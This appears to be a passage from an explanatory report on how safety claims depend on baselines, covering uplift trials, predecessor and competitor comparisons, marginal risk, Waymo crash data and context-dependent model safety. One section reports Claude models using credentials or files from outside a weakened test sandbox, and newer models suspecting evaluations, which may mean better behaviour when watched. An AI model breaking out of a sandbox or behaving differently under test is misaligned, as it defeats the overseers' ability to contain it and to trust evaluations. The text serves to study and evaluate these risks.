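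Published medical trials show the same dependence on the baseline, without involving hazardous tasks. In McDuff and colleagues' study of difficult diagnoses, search engines and other standard resources alone raised clinicians' success rate by about ten percentage points. An evaluator who used unaided clinicians as the control group would credit the model with those points too. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group could search the web and named a relevant condition more often than the people who used a model, so the uplift on that measure was negative. The same models might have looked helpful if the control group had relied on memory alone.

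Raman and colleagues report that studies of weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with internet searches. They accept that comparing a model with others already available can be useful for judging what one release adds, but argue against using only that comparison. A provider can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, whereas an open-weight release is permanent. Raman and colleagues write that letting developers of open models keep justifying each release by comparison with the last "would be a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

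Whether to test novices or experts depends on the threat. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical threats concerns novices who might recreate a known threat, and part of its "Critical" level concerns experts who might develop a new one. Results from novices can't show whether a model gives experts that ability. In the table, experts gain only 4 points over web search, but they started at 70%, and an expert who succeeds may be able to do far more damage. There are also many more novices than experts. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each made one attempt, switching from web search to the new model would add 150 successes among the novices and fewer than one among the experts. To judge which group is the greater concern, an evaluator would need to multiply those numbers by the harm from each kind of success.

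The version of the model tested also affects what a safety claim can show. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A trial of the public version measures the model and its safeguards together. Its result may be reassuring about ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about someone who can get round the safeguards, or about an open-weight model whose users can remove them.

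Small trials can easily miss a real effect. With 100 novices in each group, the 15-point uplift over web search has a 95% interval of about 3 to 27 points, and the 3-point uplift over the earlier model has an interval of about −10 to 16. The second difference is not statistically significant, but the uplift could still be as high as 16 points. Suppose the developer has set a limit of 10 points. Raman and colleagues describe one test that requires the average uplift to be below the limit and another that requires the upper end of the interval to be below it. The new model passes only the first. To pass the second with the same success rates, the developer would need about 350 novices in each group. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample whenever the interval includes the limit.

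Finding people to work without AI is getting harder. METR is redesigning its study of developers' productivity for this reason, and a trial of a dangerous task could have the same problem. If a fifth of the web-search group secretly used the new model, that group's success rate would rise from 20% to 23%, and the measured uplift would fall from 15 points to 12. If the search engine gives AI-written answers, the control group is using AI even when everyone obeys the rules, so it is closer to a post-AI baseline than the label "web search only" suggests.

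### Comparing a model with its predecessor

The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer can test both versions under identical conditions. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It placed models in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

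The new model's rate is more than 90% lower than Mythos 5's, which is strong evidence of improvement on this test. Its rate is hardly different from Opus 5.5's. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, the 95% interval for a gap of 0.2 percentage points would run from about 1.7 points in the new model's favour to 1.3 points against it. For this one behaviour, a launch announcement could fairly call the new model either "far safer than its predecessor" or "about as safe as Opus 5.5".

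Neither comparison shows that 3.1% is acceptable. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, but that judgement needs more evidence than a fall from a high rate. Total harm also depends on how much each model is used. If Mythos 5 were placed in 1,000 situations like those in the test and Mythos 5.2 in 20,000, the older model would leave its sandbox about 390 times and the newer one about 620 times. The test scenarios are also artificial, so 3.1% is not a rate for ordinary work.

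The two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and the newer model suspects one more often, part of the improvement could disappear in real use, though the figures don't show how much.

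Comparisons of this kind also appear in European regulation. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A template that METR (2025) published for company safety frameworks under the Code includes a step called "Similarly safe or safer models" in its risk assessment process, straight after the step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

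That order makes sense, because similarity to another model is reassuring only if someone has already shown that the other model's risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on similarity also inherits any mistakes in the earlier assessment. Small increases in risk can also add up over successive models. If model B's risk is within 5% of model A's, and C's is within 5% of B's, C can be more than 10% riskier than A. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that had its own full assessment, instead of with the one just before it.

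### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A comparison with competitors can affect which safeguards a company keeps. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table gives the relevant clauses from three of those frameworks as they stood then.

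| Company and date of framework | When it may relax its requirements | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | To confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
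| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | No matching promise in the clause |

The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI had become broader. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction by removing a sentence from February 2025 under which its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

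Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical.

OpenAI's clause was still part of its policy in September 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework and referred readers to the 2025 version. It was already rewriting that version, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU. At the time, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

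The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use another. Safeguards also take time and money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that adds such safeguards alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable, but argue that a company would have to establish three things before relying on it.

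First, the company must know that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability. This is difficult to establish even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Second, the company must know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, although competitors keep some of theirs secret. Third, it must show that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase total risk.

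For misuse, this third step holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone. Attackers may already be using the better-known model and never look for another.

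The argument mostly fails for accidents. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. The first gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000, and the second, which has better safeguards, to one in a million. Together they harm 110 people. If the second company lowers its safeguards to match the first, its marginal risk relative to that competitor is zero, yet the two chatbots now harm 200 people. The availability of equally bad advice elsewhere does not help the second company's users.

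OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only slightly limits how far it can weaken its safeguards. If its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the other developer's stop 50%, OpenAI could fall to 51% and still keep that promise. Most of the limit therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether an increase is "meaningful".

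Such clauses can also lead to successive cuts in safety standards. If each company may follow the least careful one, a single defector can lower standards across the industry. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, because each could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has itself warned of "risk creep" and suggested that common practices could help.

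Williams and colleagues read the European Code of Practice as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, meaning the protection of the model itself. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same when deciding on safeguards against harmful behaviour.

### Whether to give up marginal risk

Some critics would drop the concept altogether, arguing that people don't normally excuse a danger just because others create it too. A laboratory whose poor security might let a virus leak is not excused because a second laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues give a partial counterexample. When several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may count as relatively low, but biosecurity research is under strict outside supervision, unlike most AI development.

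Arithmetic supports the critics when the risks are large. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same irreversible disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. If any one company stopped, the chance would still be about 94%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. The five contributions add up to about 16 points, so most of the risk is attributed to no company. If each company's chance were 1%, the effect would nearly vanish, because the total would be 4.9% and each company would add almost a full point.

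Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing. Some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable anyway.

If developers gave up marginal risk as a baseline, they would need an absolute limit, as aviation has. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can defend such a figure because they understand how aircraft parts fail and have long records. Estimates for AI catastrophes rest largely on expert judgement and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier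 AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

A limit is useful even if it is uncertain, because it can stop a gradual increase that a marginal test would allow. If a regulator set a ceiling of $30 million a year for the forged invoices, the new model would pass at $27 million. If each later release added 5%, the next two would also pass, at $28.4 million and $29.8 million, but the third would fail, at $31.3 million. A marginal test with a 5% limit would have approved all three later releases.

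Alaga and Chen would keep using marginal risk, but they want developers to state their baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do the last of these alone, because total risk includes the risk from other companies' models. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. Ziosi and colleagues list how to decide whether combined AI risks are acceptable as an open problem.

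## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Road traffic has long records of harm, which most uses of AI lack, so safety claims about driverless cars can be based on actual crashes. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo says these taxis had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026.

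Researchers usually compare crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about 183 in total. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77, so its own is 82% lower. With 183 crashes, chance could move that figure only to between about 79% and 85%, but using a different human rate can change it much more.

### Which crashes to count

American operators of driverless cars have to report their crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Until 2025 they had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or more than roughly $1,000 of damage, and many don't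 report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

Early comparisons that ignored differences in crash reporting rules made driverless cars look much less safe than conventional cars. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found one crash per 42,017 miles for test vehicles and one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. Much of that twelvefold gap could come from minor bumps that only the test companies had to report.

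One remedy is to raise the human figure. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If police reports give 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, the corrected rate is 2.56 / (1 − 0.32), or 3.77. This correction would raise Waymo's advantage from 74% to 82%. The correction for crashes that only damage property is larger and less certain, which is a good reason to concentrate on injuries. Waymo cites two estimates of the unreported share, 60% and 69.7%, which would turn 100 reported crashes into 250 or 330.

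The other remedy is to discard the minor crashes on the driverless side. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for IIHS by reading the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%.

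That interval doesn't cover errors of judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS classed as not reportable, or roughly 92 crashes. If all of them had been driverless Waymo crashes that belonged in the count, the rate would have been 3.1 per million, still 23% below the human rate. So Waymo's rate appears to be lower than the human rate, though how much lower depends on how the crashes are coded. People also often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, which causes an error in the opposite direction.

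Jang found that the federal data can also mislead about how serious crashes are. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed, but operators also send tow trucks for driverless cars that are barely damaged and can't resume driving. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. If any tow makes a crash serious, reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no serious reversing crashes remain.

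The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human figure should also count vehicles. In an example from Waymo, two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Each has had one crash in 100 miles, but dividing one crash by 200 miles makes them look twice as safe as they are.

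### Matching the streets, the hours and the cars

Crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, and a taxi fleet spends more time there than most drivers do. Waymo therefore excludes motorways from the human data and weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there, just as a tester can weight categories of task. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, for an average of 3. If the taxis drive three-quarters of their miles in the centre, the human rate weighted to match is 5. A taxi fleet with a rate of 2 would be 60% lower than the rate for people on the same streets, but only 33% lower than the city average.

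Crash rates in real cities differ by at least as much. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark and 66% below the Phoenix one.

Matching by area still leaves some differences between Waymo's driving and people's. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the hours its cars drive. If taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark sets the human crash rate too low and understates Waymo's advantage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark. Without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether the cars drive worse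 in the dark or drive more at night. The site also reports that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes at lower speeds do less damage, so slower streets may account for some of the reduction in injuries.

Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and newer cars have better safety equipment. To test how much this matters, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against all human drivers and, separately, against people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, but a liability claim requires someone to seek payment from the driver's insurer. Liability claims are therefore a better measure of crashes the driver may have caused than of all the crashes a car is in.

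The table shows how the result changes with the harm counted and the comparison group. The 74% is calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Harm counted | Human comparison group | Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes likely to be reported to police | All drivers in the same areas | 50 million | 68% |
| Crashes with any injury | All drivers, matched by area, police reports only | 271.3 million | 74% |
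| Crashes with any injury | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | All drivers, matched by area, police reports only | 271.3 million | 95% |
| Property damage claims | All cars | 25 million | 88% |
| Property damage claims | Cars from 2018 to 2021 | 25 million | 86% |
| Injury claims | All cars | 25 million | 92% |
| Injury claims | Cars from 2018 to 2021 | 25 million | 90% |

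Waymo's rate of injury claims was 8% of the rate for all cars and 10% of the rate for newer cars. Those reductions of 92% and 90% look similar, but they imply that the rate for newer cars was about a fifth lower than the rate for all cars. A fleet with a rate 15% lower than that for all cars would therefore have looked worse than the newer cars.

In a single city, the choice of measure can matter much more. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than the human rate, while Waymo's own injury figures there show a 90% reduction. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police in one city record few minor crashes, people there will seem to drive more safely than they do. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's rate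 was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published the same kind of comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* at 7.1 million miles and again at 56.7 million. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% lower than the human rate. That figure has hardly changed since, although the fleet has now driven nearly forty times as far.

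### Empty cars

An empty driverless car has no occupants who could be hurt in a crash, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang looked at crashes above a set severity and found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

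Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than in the human benchmark. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain the lower rate of airbag deployments.

Empty miles raise a different problem when the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car. If a Waymo drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, the trip exposes other road users to twice the distance. Assuming the car crashes equally often with and without a passenger, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven becomes 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is 64% below the human benchmark, rather than 82%. The advantage would disappear only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human-driven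 mile.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to compare. There have been about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A driverless fleet could therefore drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be no safer than human drivers.

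If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so r = 3.0 / n

A fleet therefore needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. It needs about 474 million miles if there is one death, and about 630 million if there are two.

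Even a much safer fleet would often fail this test. If its true rate were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, it would average 1.5 deaths over 300 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. By then the company will also have changed the software many times. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, so a good record over 300 million miles doesn't establish that the newest version is as safe as the older ones.

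Swiss Re's studies of Waymo show that a count of zero can be misleading. In the first, Waymo had no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 / 3.8, or about 0.8 claims per million miles. The later study covered 25 million miles and found some injury claims, though 92% fewer than for human drivers.

Waymo said in its data through December 2025 that it had too few miles to compare deaths separately. It combines them with serious injuries, and its June 2026 figures imply 3 such crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The count may rise because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, but even 6 crashes would be a reduction of 90%. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who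 set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations help while there are too few deaths to compare, but they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 380,000 miles by July 2026, 凤凰网 reports, which is too few to conclude much about their crash rate. IIHS's data did not include them. Even if they had no police-reportable crashes in that distance, the same upper bound would be 3 / 0.38, or 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate that IIHS found.

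Tesla's older safety claims are about Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. For years, the company's quarterly reports gave the miles driven per crash with Autopilot on, counting crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. They compared this figure with a national average based on police-reported crashes. The two figures therefore used different definitions of a crash, and they also differed in the types of road and the age of the cars they covered.

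A hypothetical example shows the effect those differences can have. Suppose an assistance system has no effect on safety, and that people have 1 police-reported crash per million miles on motorways and 4 on other roads. The average driver does 30% of their miles on motorways, but 90% of miles driven with the system are on motorways. Half of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, and newer cars crash 15% less often.

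| Differences between the two sides | Assisted cars, crashes per million miles | National average | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0% |
| Road type | 1.30 | 3.10 | 58% |
| Road type and crash definition | 0.65 | 3.10 | 79% |
| Road type, crash definition and age of car | 0.55 | 3.10 | 82% |

A system that had no effect on safety would appear to prevent 82% of crashes, as large a reduction as Waymo found after matching roads and crash definitions. Tesla also published a figure for its own cars driven without Autopilot. Comparing against that figure is fairer because the crash definition is the same and the cars are of similar age, but it still mixes motorways with city streets. Separate crash rates for each type of road would fix most of the remaining problem.

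### Which driver to beat

The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company argued against comparing its cars only with "drivers at their worst" and sought a benchmark based on a nominally safe driver. Its public safety data now compare its cars with all drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo still uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard when it tests how well its software avoids collisions.

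Suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 10% of human miles and causes 40% of injury crashes. The rate for the other 90% of miles is then 3.77 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 is 73% lower. For attentive drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and distracted miles would have to account for 84% of all injury crashes. Waymo therefore probably has a lower injury-crash rate than sober, attentive drivers too, but by less than the headline figure.

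An attentive driver can't prevent every crash. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The 40% reduction is closer to a limit on what one careful car can achieve among human drivers.

Driverless taxis often replace professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark, and Cruise had a significantly higher one. The study covered only about one million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and Waymo says that no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes. Even so, the difference between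 the two companies is a reason to avoid claims about "driverless cars" in general. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless miles.

A city deciding whether to admit a driverless fleet should normally compare it with the average driver on its own streets, because the fleet will mix with those drivers and replace some of them. That comparison shows how much risk the fleet would add or remove. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one with a driver needs the crash rate of professional drivers, and a careful driver considering a driverless taxi instead of driving needs the rate for attentive drivers. An engineer reviewing a single crash can apply a stricter standard, such as whether an alert person would have braked in time, even if the fleet's average is far better than any human group's.

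## Deciding for which users and settings a system is safe

Waymo's crash figures cover particular cities, and few people would take them as evidence of how safe its cars would be on icy mountain roads. Claims that a language model is safe often aren't limited to particular users or settings, although the same model may answer a nurse, a teenager worried about her weight and a fraudster. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can judge a model's safety without first specifying its users and setting.

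### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until someone specifies the context in which people will use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and the argument has five steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as an honest one, because the harmful part is the attachment or the linked page.
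2. The model doesn't see that context, and a person with bad intentions can hide it.
3. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can block the harmful ones only by refusing both.
4. Refusing both usually costs too much. It would mean no help with business emails, for example, or with ordinary biology.
5. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming email.

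The downside of refusing a type of request depends on what share of those requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests for persuasive business emails, and 100 of them come from fraudsters. Refusing them all would block 999 honest requests for each fraudulent one. If 99 in 100 requests for some other kind of content were harmful, a blanket refusal would block one harmless request for every 99 harmful ones.

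Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because that is a much smaller loss than refusing all emails.

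The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that changing the model is sometimes a good way to reduce a risk. Other risks are better addressed by changing the product or its surroundings, and O'Keefe objects to any general rule that excludes one kind of remedy.

Both positions can be right because they answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether someone can judge safety by examining a model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make its use safer. Better brakes make a car safer on almost any road, but nobody can work out its accident rate without knowing the roads and the drivers. Similarly, a developer can truthfully claim that new training halved the number of harmful answers on a particular test, but the claim that the model is safe is much broader and must specify a setting.

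### Hazards in one setting and hazards in every setting

Safety engineers have long assessed machines where people will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. It starts from hazards, which are situations that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose. In their example, the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in two workplaces.

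| | Care home | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| People most at risk | Frail residents who may move unpredictably | Maintenance staff |
| Main precautions | Limits on the robot's force; highly reliable control software | Switching off its autonomy before maintenance and restoring it from a safe distance |

"Upstream" safety covers hazards that developers look for before anyone has chosen a use for a model, such as its ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape human control. A product built on the model may inherit these abilities as well as the model's faults. Suppose a hospital uses one AI product to write discharge summaries and another to check them, and each overlooks 5% of drug interactions. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of interactions. If both products run on the same underlying model, the figure could be as high as 5%.

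Even an upstream hazard depends on assumptions about the world. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a threshold for models that help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Such harm requires a person with hostile intent and the necessary resources, so the threshold concerns society as well as the model. An upstream claim therefore needs a users field, even if the entry is as broad as "anyone with internet access and no scientific training".

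Carmakers have tried to assess parts without knowing where they will go. McDermid and colleagues describe a case in which one of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Engineers had to analyse every possible arrangement, which was harder than analysing one real design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The setting also determines what failure rate people can accept. Engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards sometimes succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues write that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. The same rate would matter much less in an app that suggests recipes than in one that controls a syringe pump.

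For these reasons, a traditional safety case covers only one stated use of a system in one described environment, as in the British defence standard that Habli and colleagues quote. Describing that environment takes care. In one intensive care unit they discuss, the written procedure required nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug, but in emergencies doctors sometimes told nurses to go ahead and wrote the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the written procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

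### The same advice for different people

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the harm from relying on flawed medical or legal advice, where they thought studying models made sense. But the user's circumstances matter for advice too, even when the user has nothing to hide. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 questions about health and 24 about personal finance. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn some into general questions without personal details. One was how to choose between paying off debt and investing.

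The researchers put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To create the users, they recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These recruits invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each by 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each of eight themes, or 72 in all.

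The judge was another language model, OpenAI's o3. It rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of the warnings, then combined these ratings into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored each answer once without any details of the user and once with a user profile. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the profile and the judge's instructions for using it.

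| Topic and model | No user details | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

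The average safety rating was about 5 ("safe") without user details and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Ratings varied much less between the three models than between users, so choosing the best-rated model would do little for the people at greatest risk.

In one case, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. These habits could trigger a relapse in the user described in the profile, a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

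A second case is less convincing. A single parent with an unstable income of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer suggests putting the money in a savings account while the parent decides. At 20% interest on the debt and 4% on the savings, that would cost about $47 a month. But the answer later recommends paying off any debt with interest above 7% or 8%, so a reader who followed all of it would pay off the card.

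The judge's instructions also built in part of the gap by allowing it to take a point off for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. Even if the judge had taken off that point every time, a gap of about 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain for the highly vulnerable. But the extra point could fully account for the higher scores for users with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts checked the judge's ratings. The profiles are also not a representative sample, so the study can't show what share of real users get unsafe advice.

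Real users might close the gap by describing their own circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question, chosen using two rankings. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings gave similar results, partly because they shared about four of their top five facts.

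When the question included five facts about the user, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4. When those were the facts the professionals ranked highest, the gap between judging with and without a profile fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance. In health, it fell from over 2 points to about 1.3 or 1.4 for Claude and Gemini. This is a substantial improvement, but a gap remained, possibly because five facts out of 14 can omit the one that matters, or because a model given the right fact may not adapt its advice enough. The judge's option to take off a point could also explain much of it.

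The experiment used single questions, but a real chatbot can ask for missing details or remember them from earlier conversations. It could therefore do better than these scores suggest if it asks the right questions. Members of the public who used medical chatbots often left out important symptoms, so a developer can't rely on users to volunteer them.

### Who rates the answers, and in which language

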